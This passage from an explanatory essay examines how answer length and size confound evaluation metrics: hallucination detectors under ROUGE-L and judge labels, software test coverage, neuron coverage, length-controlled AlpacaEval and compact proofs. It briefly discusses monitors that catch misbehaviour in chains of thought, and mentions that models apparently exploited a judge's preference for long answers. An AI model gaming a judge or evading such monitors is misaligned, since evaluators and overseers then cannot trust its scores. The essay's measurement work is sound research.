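In the example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the good detector's lead over chance is halved. The same factor applies to every detector of this kind. A poor labeller therefore makes them all look worse but still ranks them correctly, as long as there is enough data and the labels are better than chance.

If the labeller's mistakes do correlate with a detector's scores, the resulting error in its evaluation depends on the detector. When the labeller wrongly fails long answers, a detector that tends to flag long answers is rated too high, and one that tends to flag short answers is rated too low (it would get 0.29 in the example). Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error. Santilli and colleagues point out that length is only one possible cause of such a correlation. Rare words, for instance, could make a model less certain and also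 make its answer overlap less with the reference.

### Why common labellers fail long answers

The most common labeller in this field is ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers originally designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If the answer has n words, the reference has r, and they share s, then the usual F1 version is:

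ROUGE-L F1 = 2s / (n + r)

In one example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model gave the correct year in a 12-word sentence that also named the author. The sentence shares one word with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as wrong under the paper's threshold of 0.3. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes", and the model's answer of "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and counts as right.

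Under the formula, even an answer that contains the whole reference falls below the 0.3 threshold once it is about 5.7 times as long as the reference. This explains the paper's finding that answers over 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were accurate. The effect on the labels can be large. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google questions, 7.8% of Mistral 7B's answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% under a GPT-4o-mini judge.

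Many detectors' scores also depend on answer length. One of the simplest detectors uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 50-token answer 0.5%. The longer answer therefore gets a far more doubtful score, even though each of its tokens is just as probable.

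Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four sets of questions, changing only the labeller. They compared seven labellers of three kinds:

- **Word overlap:** ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 (which ignores word order) and the similar SQuAD score.
- **Similarity of numerical representations:** BERTScore and SentenceBERT.
- **Language models as judges:** AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt.

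The detectors' ranking changed with the labeller. Sequence probability, perplexity (roughly, how low a probability the model gave each token on average) and trained probes moved the most. Counting tokens or characters was competitive under the first two kinds of labeller but came last under the judges.

To find out which labels to trust, they had four people check each of 450 randomly chosen answers. The two judges agreed best with these human checks, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L, which divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference alone. This removes the penalty for long answers, but as with other recall measures, a model could pass by listing several answers that include the right one.

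They recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking its judgments against people's on the same task. They also warn against using the same model in both the judge and the detector, because the two could then share mistakes unrelated to length. Their own check covers only questions with a single short answer.

### How well does length do by itself?

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how closely the scores of six detectors follow answer length on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary across repeated answers, correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. A correlation of 0.89 is much too high to come only from wrong answers tending to be longer, which would make any good detector correlate somewhat with length. Perplexity correlated with length at 0.84 on Llama and −0.42 on Mistral, so the direction of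 the bias can depend on the model.

The table shows average AUROCs for Mistral on three sets of questions. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. Length-normalised entropy averages uncertainty per token over repeated answers. eRank and LogDet measure the spread of the model's internal states.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
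|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Answer length easily beats every detector with ROUGE-L labels, but it comes third with judge labels, where every score is lower. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on NQ-Open, calculated by dividing the difference by the lower score. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31%.

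Most of the disagreement between ROUGE-L and the judge can disappear when answers look like the references. When the researchers put five examples of short answers in the prompt, perplexity scored an average of 0.78 for Llama under both labellers. Mistral's results still differed a lot, with answer length scoring 0.865 under ROUGE-L and 0.693 under the judge.

In a more direct test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers to make the answers longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.85 to 0.94 after one repetition and 0.96 after four.

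Length still predicts errors better than chance when the judge grades the answers, at 0.64 to 0.69 depending on the model and prompt. Refusals might explain part of this, since they count as wrong and are longer than a one-word answer. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. But Mistral refused only 117, and length predicted its errors about as well (0.66 against 0.69 for Llama). The judge could also have a length bias, but in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the errors of a language model used as a detector correlated only weakly with length (0.17, which explains about 3% of the variation). More likely, most of the remaining signal comes from wrong answers really being longer on average.

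### When longer answers are wrong more often

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) examined this using RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote from supplied text. People marked every passage that the supplied text contradicted or didn't support, so the labels don't depend on ROUGE. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty estimator tested, which uses the model's attention weights, had 0.69.

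Longer answers can fail more often even if the model's error rate per sentence stays the same, because a single marked passage makes the whole answer count as wrong. Errors add up over long answers just as false alarms add up over long transcripts. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing a hallucination, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would fail. Most of the failures are also small. Of Llama-2-13B's 1,110 answers with a hallucination, only 479 had one or more covering at least a tenth of the text. The type of task could also contribute, if some tasks both need longer answers and lead to more errors. Agnimo and colleagues note that their length groups don't isolate a causal effect.

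Whatever the cause, length is a real but crude warning sign here for anyone who needs an answer with no unsupported claims. Within each fifth, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. If the error rate rises in even steps from 27% to 85% across the fifths, knowing only which fifth an answer belongs to gives an AUROC of about 0.74, which is nearly all of length's predictive value.

Results from medical images are similar. *HalluCXR* (2026) tests models that describe chest X-rays, and reports that answer length alone predicts hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.78. For narrow questions, where all the answers are short, the AUROC was 0.45. The shortest fifth of answers had more hallucinations than the next fifth (59% against 35%), largely because one model writes short answers that are often wrong. Pooling models can therefore hide or distort the effect of length within each model.

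Agnimo and colleagues found that the estimators did not depend on length in any consistent way. Sequence probability remained useful within all five length groups for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but was near or below chance within the groups for both Llama models. So its overall AUROC of 0.63 on Llama-2-13B probably comes mostly from length, while its 0.76 on Mistral does not. The attention-based estimator's AUROC rose with length on Llama-2-13B, from 0.50 in the shortest fifth of answers to 0.77 in the longest, but showed no such trend on Mistral. The 0.77 is imprecise because only about 60 answers in the longest fifth had no hallucination.

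### Taking length out of the score

The obvious correction is to divide by length. Sequence probability, on a logarithmic scale, adds up the model's surprise at each token, and perplexity is based on the average instead. Agnimo and colleagues tested both on RAGTruth:

| AUROC on RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total surprise (sequence probability) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
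| Average surprise (perplexity) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Dividing by length made the detector worse for all three models, and worse than chance for two of them. The total and the average always rank two answers of equal length in the same order, so the whole difference must come from comparisons between answers of different lengths. Later tokens may be easier to predict, which would lower the average for long answers and make them look safe even though they are wrong more often. If so, dividing by length reversed the length bias rather than removing it.

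Comparing answers of similar length avoids this problem, because it doesn't assume that surprise grows in proportion to length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) matched faithful and hallucinated answers by word count for four models on two sets of questions. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity still had 0.81 to 0.91, so perplexity clearly depended on something other than length.

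However, those high scores may not carry over to errors that models make on their own. Ansari and Agrahari created the hallucinations by having a model insert a false detail, and a detail that doesn't fit the source is likely to be surprising. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, which contain errors that models made unprompted, perplexity scored 0.58 on average. Matching on length also leaves other confounds in place. When the models received only one retrieved passage, perplexity's score fell to 0.20 and 0.29 in two of the settings, apparently because the models confidently filled the gaps from memory.

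*Actionable Hallucination Detection* keeps all the answers, divides them into four equal groups by length, and reports AUROC for each group. Its detector, which uses the model's internal states, scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in every group, while the language model used for comparison scored between 0.89 and 0.97. The detector led in all four groups, so length can't explain much of its lead. On the longest tenth of answers, the detector scored 0.87 and the language model 0.80, but there are only 31 of these answers, too few to say which is better.

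If the labeller is biased against long answers, the labels need fixing, because removing length from the detector's score by matching or regression would leave correct answers marked as wrong. If the labels are sound, a comparison at equal length shows whether a detector responds to anything besides length, but it gives little evidence of how useful the detector will be on answers of mixed length. A fair report would give the overall AUROC, the AUROC within length groups, and the AUROC of length alone.

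## When should size be adjusted for, and with which method?

Adjusting for size is justified when larger objects score higher only because of how the metric counts. If they score higher because they give their users more information, adjusting removes the effect we want to measure. Either cause can produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show whether to adjust.

### Two causal paths

Suppose a developer raises a model's reasoning effort, which increases the share of long chains of thought (CoTs) from 20% to 80%. At both levels of effort, a monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour in long CoTs and 40% in short ones. Its overall recall therefore rises from 48% to 72%. But comparing long CoTs with long ones, and short with short, shows no improvement.

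More reasoning effort can produce a longer CoT, which reveals more of the model's plan and so gives the monitor the evidence to catch more. Length is then a mediator, meaning a step through which a cause has its effect. Comparing CoTs of equal length blocks that step, so a result of zero effect would mislead anyone deciding how much effort to use.

On the other path, the longer CoT only contains more words that could trigger a flag, so the monitor flags more good and bad behaviour alike. The zero is then correct, because the monitor is no better at telling the two apart. This would be visible in its false positive rate, which would also rise.

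Strictly speaking, a confounder is a common cause. For example, a hard problem might both lengthen the CoT and make the model more likely to cheat. Adjusting for difficulty would then be better, since length is only a rough proxy for it. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, point out that statistics alone can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. In both cases, the correlation shrinks when researchers hold the third variable fixed.

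Experiments can distinguish them by changing size and content separately. The simplest one pads the object with material that adds nothing, such as repeated sentences, so any rise in the score must come from size. Rewarding a model for CoT length alone, as in the control experiments described earlier, applies the same idea during training. A padding test covers only the kind of padding used, so a grader that ignores repeated sentences might still reward new sentences that add nothing.

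Shortening is harder, because somebody has to show that the short version lost nothing. One way is to have readers answer the same questions from both versions. If they do equally well but the long version scores better on the metric, the difference in score comes from length.

Researchers can also keep the size fixed and change the content, for example by replacing the true reason in an explanation with a false one of the same length. If the score stays the same, the metric isn't sensitive to that content.

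Padding can also show how large a correction should be. Suppose padding CoTs to twice their length raises a score by 3 points, while letting the model write twice as much raises it by 10. If the effects of length and content add up, about 7 points come from content. Subtracting 3 points would keep those 7, whereas comparing only CoTs of equal length could remove all 10.

### Class size and software faults

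Software engineers have argued about size for more than 25 years. One dispute concerns classes, the units of code that bundle data with the functions that use it. Researchers proposed many measures of a class's complexity and showed that classes with high scores had more faults. But complex classes also tend to be long, and a long class has more places for a fault.

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested this on 174 classes from a telecommunications system, 70 of which had faults that showed up in use. They first predicted faults from each complexity measure alone, then added the number of lines of code to the regression. The last two columns show how much the odds of a fault multiply when the measure rises by one standard deviation, so 1 means no relationship:

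| Measure | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, size ignored | Odds multiplier, size included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods in the class, weighted by complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods the class has or calls directly | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to those inherited | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Links to other classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

No measure had a statistically significant relationship with faults once the model included size. El Emam and colleagues concluded that such studies should always control for size. They published a journal version in 2001.

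Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come causally before the variable it confounds, and that size doesn't. The objection is strongest for measures that count methods, because a programmer who adds a method also adds lines, so size is partly a result of the thing being measured. Holding size fixed tests whether a class with many short methods has more faults than one with a few long methods, which is a reasonable question but not the one the earlier studies asked.

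Even if Evanco is right about causes, the result matters to someone who only wants to know which classes to inspect, because counting lines in this system would have worked about as well as using the more elaborate measures. That may not hold for other systems. El Emam and colleagues reanalysed data from another system, with 32 classes, and found that six design measures still predicted faults after controlling for size.

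Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, later examined seven measures in 23 systems. They tested whether size was a mediator and whether it was a moderator (a variable that changes the strength of a relationship). Size was a consistent mediator for only one measure, the number of links to other classes. The other results differed between systems, so the researchers recommend testing the effect of size in one's own data rather than always controlling for it. Their mediation test assumes a direction of cause and effect that the data can't confirm.

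### Test coverage

A second dispute, closer to the metrics in AI safety, is about code coverage. A test suite is a collection of small programs that check whether a larger program works, and its code coverage is the share of the larger program that runs during the tests. Developers often use coverage as a sign of how well a suite will find faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by randomly drawing from the developers' own tests. They made 1,000 suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and larger). They measured a suite's effectiveness by how many mutants it detected, where a mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate error.

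When they ignored suite size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95. Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered it. The correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. They concluded that high coverage is a poor target, but that low coverage is useful for finding code that needs more tests.

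Their other measure of effectiveness divides the number of mutants a suite detects by the number in the code it runs. Suppose suite A runs half of a program and detects 80% of the mutants in that half, while suite B runs 60% of the program and detects 70% of the mutants in that part. If the mutants are spread evenly, A detects 40% of all mutants and B detects 42%, so B finds more errors even though A tests the code it runs more thoroughly. Dividing by the number of mutants in the covered code removes the main benefit of coverage, since a test can't find an error in code it never runs. For one program, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was 0.81 on the raw measure and −0.35 on the divided one.

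Chen, Gopinath and colleagues object to drawing random test suites of a fixed size. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature or reach untested code, not to reach a certain number of tests, so the size of a suite is a result of those choices. Coverage may therefore cause both the size and the success of a suite, and holding size fixed would then block part of coverage's effect.

They also found a statistical problem in studies that measure whether a suite detects one real fault. Detection is a yes-or-no outcome, so its correlation with another variable can't reach 1. If the other variable follows a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the fault. A random tenth of the tests would contain at least one of them 91% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation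 of only 0.56. This criticism applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of mutants instead of asking about one fault.

Their own method builds suites the way a developer might. They take tests in random order, keep each one that reaches new code, and compare the growing suite with a random suite of equal size at every step. They build a second set of suites by keeping each test that detects a new mutant. Across 231 real faults, both approaches beat random selection on average. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until there was no new code left to reach. After that, continuing with mutants found more faults than starting again with coverage or adding random tests.

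So coverage helps at equal size when it guides the choice of tests. This is consistent with the weak correlations among random suites, because those suites were not chosen to increase coverage. It suggests comparing circuit and explanation methods by what they produce, with random circuits or explanations as a baseline, rather than correlating scores among random ones of a fixed size.

### Neuron coverage

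Researchers have applied coverage to neural networks, where the tests are inputs such as images. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold. It reports that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. The networks and thresholds probably differ, but a measure that 25 random inputs can bring close to its maximum can't be used to judge how thorough a large test set is.

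Later versions are harder to max out. One of them divides each neuron's usual range into 1,000 sections and counts how many sections the inputs reach. Supporters of such measures had shown that coverage rises when researchers add adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to make the network fail. But adding them also made the test set larger. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, added the missing control on a set of 5,000 photographs:

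| Test set | Sections covered |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% |

Ordinary images raised coverage slightly more, so the rise from adversarial images wasn't evidence that coverage detects them. The researchers then built test sets of equal size with different mixtures of ordinary and adversarial inputs. Measures of which neurons or sections the inputs reach generally correlated weakly at best with the share of adversarial or failing inputs. A measure of how unusual the inputs are compared with the training data did better, correlating at least moderately with that share on more than half of the network-dataset combinations.

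Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage should never fall when tests are added to a set. They criticise NLC, a newer measure based on the variance of neurons' outputs. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the original two inputs. NLC avoids this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

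Requiring that a test set never score lower than a smaller set it contains makes sense if coverage is a checklist, since a new test can't undo what earlier tests covered. A measure that meets this requirement can show what remains untested, but it isn't enough to compare the quality of test sets of different sizes.

The same dispute shows that padding experiments can be hard to interpret, because they work only if people agree that the padding adds nothing new. NLC's designers expanded 100 images into a test set of 10,000 by adding random noise, and expected a good measure to score it below 10,000 real images. Kim and colleagues reply that a network can respond quite differently to noisy copies even if people see them as duplicates.

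### What each method assumes

| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The chosen size suits every method, and everyone counts it in the same unit | The ranking changes at another budget |
| Matched random baseline | The random objects are plausible competitors | Disconnected or mismatched random objects are too easy to beat |
| Area under a curve | The axis gives each size the weight it deserves | Changing the scale changes the winner |
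| Two-sided score, such as true and false positive rates together | Researchers can tell which inclusions are wrong | The result may depend on how common real cases are |
| Stratification (comparing within size groups) | Each group has enough cases, and size isn't a mediator | It removes real benefits, or leaves size differences inside wide groups |
| Regression | The formula fits, and the objects overlap in size | It extrapolates, or attributes quality to size |
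| Penalty on description length | There is a fair way to measure length and to trade it against accuracy | A different way of writing the description changes the score |

Two-sided scores seem the best default when someone can label the wrong inclusions, because they don't hold size fixed. A larger explanation that names more of the right factors gets credit for them and loses points only for the wrong ones. This works for monitors and planted hints, but rarely for circuits, because nobody has a list of the parts that don't matter.

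A random baseline needs no such list, but subtracting its score can remove some real information. In the film-review study, for example, longer random excerpts helped readers more than shorter ones. Reporting both scores is safer than reporting only the difference.

A curve shows the effect of size, but the area under it hides that effect, as in the area scores of the circuit benchmark MIB. If two curves don't cross, the same one ranks higher under every weighting of the sizes, and so on every scale. If they cross, the crossing point is more informative than either area.

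### Regression: length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by having each one answer 805 instructions. A judge model based on GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one from a baseline model and gives the probability that the new answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. The judge tends to give higher probabilities to longer answers, so developers could climb the ranking by making their models write more.

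Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's past decisions:

probability of winning = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I)

M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and I depends on the difficulty of the instruction. d is the length difference, s is its standard deviation, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge for this model. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability over the instructions with the length term set to zero.

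Suppose M is −0.4, φ is 1 and I is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(−1), or −0.76, so the predicted probability of winning is logistic(−1.16), or 24%. Removing the length term raises this to logistic(−0.4), or 40%. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose similarly, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

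Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, so they know the correction removes every effect that passes through it. The formula doesn't separate useful detail from padding. If half of the length term in the example came from useful detail that the short answer left out, the fair figure would be about 31%.

They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible:

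| Win rate, concise → detailed | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

They report that the variation between prompts, relative to the average score, fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the gap almost vanishes for Mixtral, shrinks only from 13.8 to 12.2 for the older GPT-4, and grows slightly for GPT-3.5. The correction may be incomplete, or the concise prompt may have made some models leave out things that readers needed. Padding the concise answers with repetition would help distinguish these explanations.

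The better argument for the correction is that it brings AlpacaEval's rankings closer to people's. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who see two anonymous answers. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that length raised the judge model's ratings more than it raised people's, which is a good reason to correct the judge. It doesn't show that length is worthless, because Arena voters can also reward it.

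Regression also let developers cheat in a new way, by cutting answers short wherever the model was doing badly. The formula would then attribute those losses to length and cancel them. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first.

Other researchers adopted the corrected score within months. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines methods for training models on preferences, describes it as a fix for the original win rate, which longer outputs could easily raise. But the formula has three weaknesses. If a model nearly always writes less than the baseline, its score at equal length is a guess about answers it seldom gives. A model may also write more on the subjects it knows best, in which case φ counts some of its skill as an effect of length. And the formula adjusts only for length, so a judge's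 preference for lists or confident phrasing still affects the score.

### Description length and compact proofs

Another approach is to penalize an explanation for its length, but it is difficult to choose how to measure length. Suppose we count the bits needed to specify which of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are in a circuit, given the circuit's size. Specifying 500 edges takes about 3,700 bits, and specifying 2,000 takes about 10,800. But specifying all of them takes no bits, because there is only one way to choose every edge, so this penalty would give the include-everything baseline the best possible score for simplicity.

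Compact proofs avoid this by penalizing claims about the model for the work needed to check them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of how small transformers work into proofs of a lower bound on their accuracy. The transformers were trained to output the largest number in a list.

The most accurate proof runs the model on every possible input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless.

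An explanation makes intermediate proofs possible. If it shows that the model attends mostly to the largest number, the proof can check the worst case for a whole group of lists instead of running each one. Each shortcut replaces an exact value with a pessimistic limit, so the accuracy that a shorter proof can guarantee is usually lower. With a better explanation, the guaranteed accuracy falls less for the same reduction in proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

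Comparing explanations by both accuracy and number of proof steps doesn't always produce a single winner. An explanation that lets us prove 90% accuracy in a million steps is better than one that needs ten million. But we can't rank 70% in 100,000 steps against 90% in a million without deciding how many extra steps a gain in accuracy justifies, so the natural result is again a curve, here of accuracy against steps.

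Compact proofs can also give a good explanation a low score. A trained model's weights contain small irregularities that no simple explanation describes. The proof must cover the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer at once, and these errors compound as the calculation proceeds. A correct explanation of the main mechanism might therefore yield only a very weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle and suggest estimating typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would give up the guarantee. They studied models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and leave larger models to future work.

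### Equal size or real cost?

Reporting scores at equal size helps separate the effect of a better method from that of a larger budget. If a new method finds more faithful circuits, other researchers need to know whether the old method would have done as well with the same number of edges. Scores that reward size also give people an incentive to increase it. When AlpacaEval was corrected for length, open models trained with human feedback fell furthest. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

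The argument for reporting the total, without adjusting for size, is that people use whole systems. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that practitioners seldom compare test suites, because they have one suite and want to know how good it is. Across many projects, it found that the share of statements a suite runs was the best predictor of how many mutants the suite detects. A developer with one suite has little reason to care whether coverage works by making the suite larger, and the operator of a CoT monitor is in a similar position.

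The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Showing that one method is better than another requires a comparison at equal size, while showing that a system is safe enough requires the total. The second kind of claim also requires a measure of the resources someone actually uses. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues note that a programmer can merge many tests into one or split one into many without changing the work involved, so they recommend measuring running time instead of counting tests.

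The unit used to measure size can reverse a ranking. Suppose that at 100 alarms a day, monitor A catches 60% of misbehaviour and monitor B catches 50%, so A is better when size is measured in alarms. But each of A's alarms takes ten minutes to check, while each of B's takes two because B quotes the suspicious passage. A team with 1,000 minutes a day can check 100 alarms from A or 500 from B, and B catches 70% at 500 alarms. That team should choose B, but a team that can tolerate only 100 interruptions a day should still choose A.
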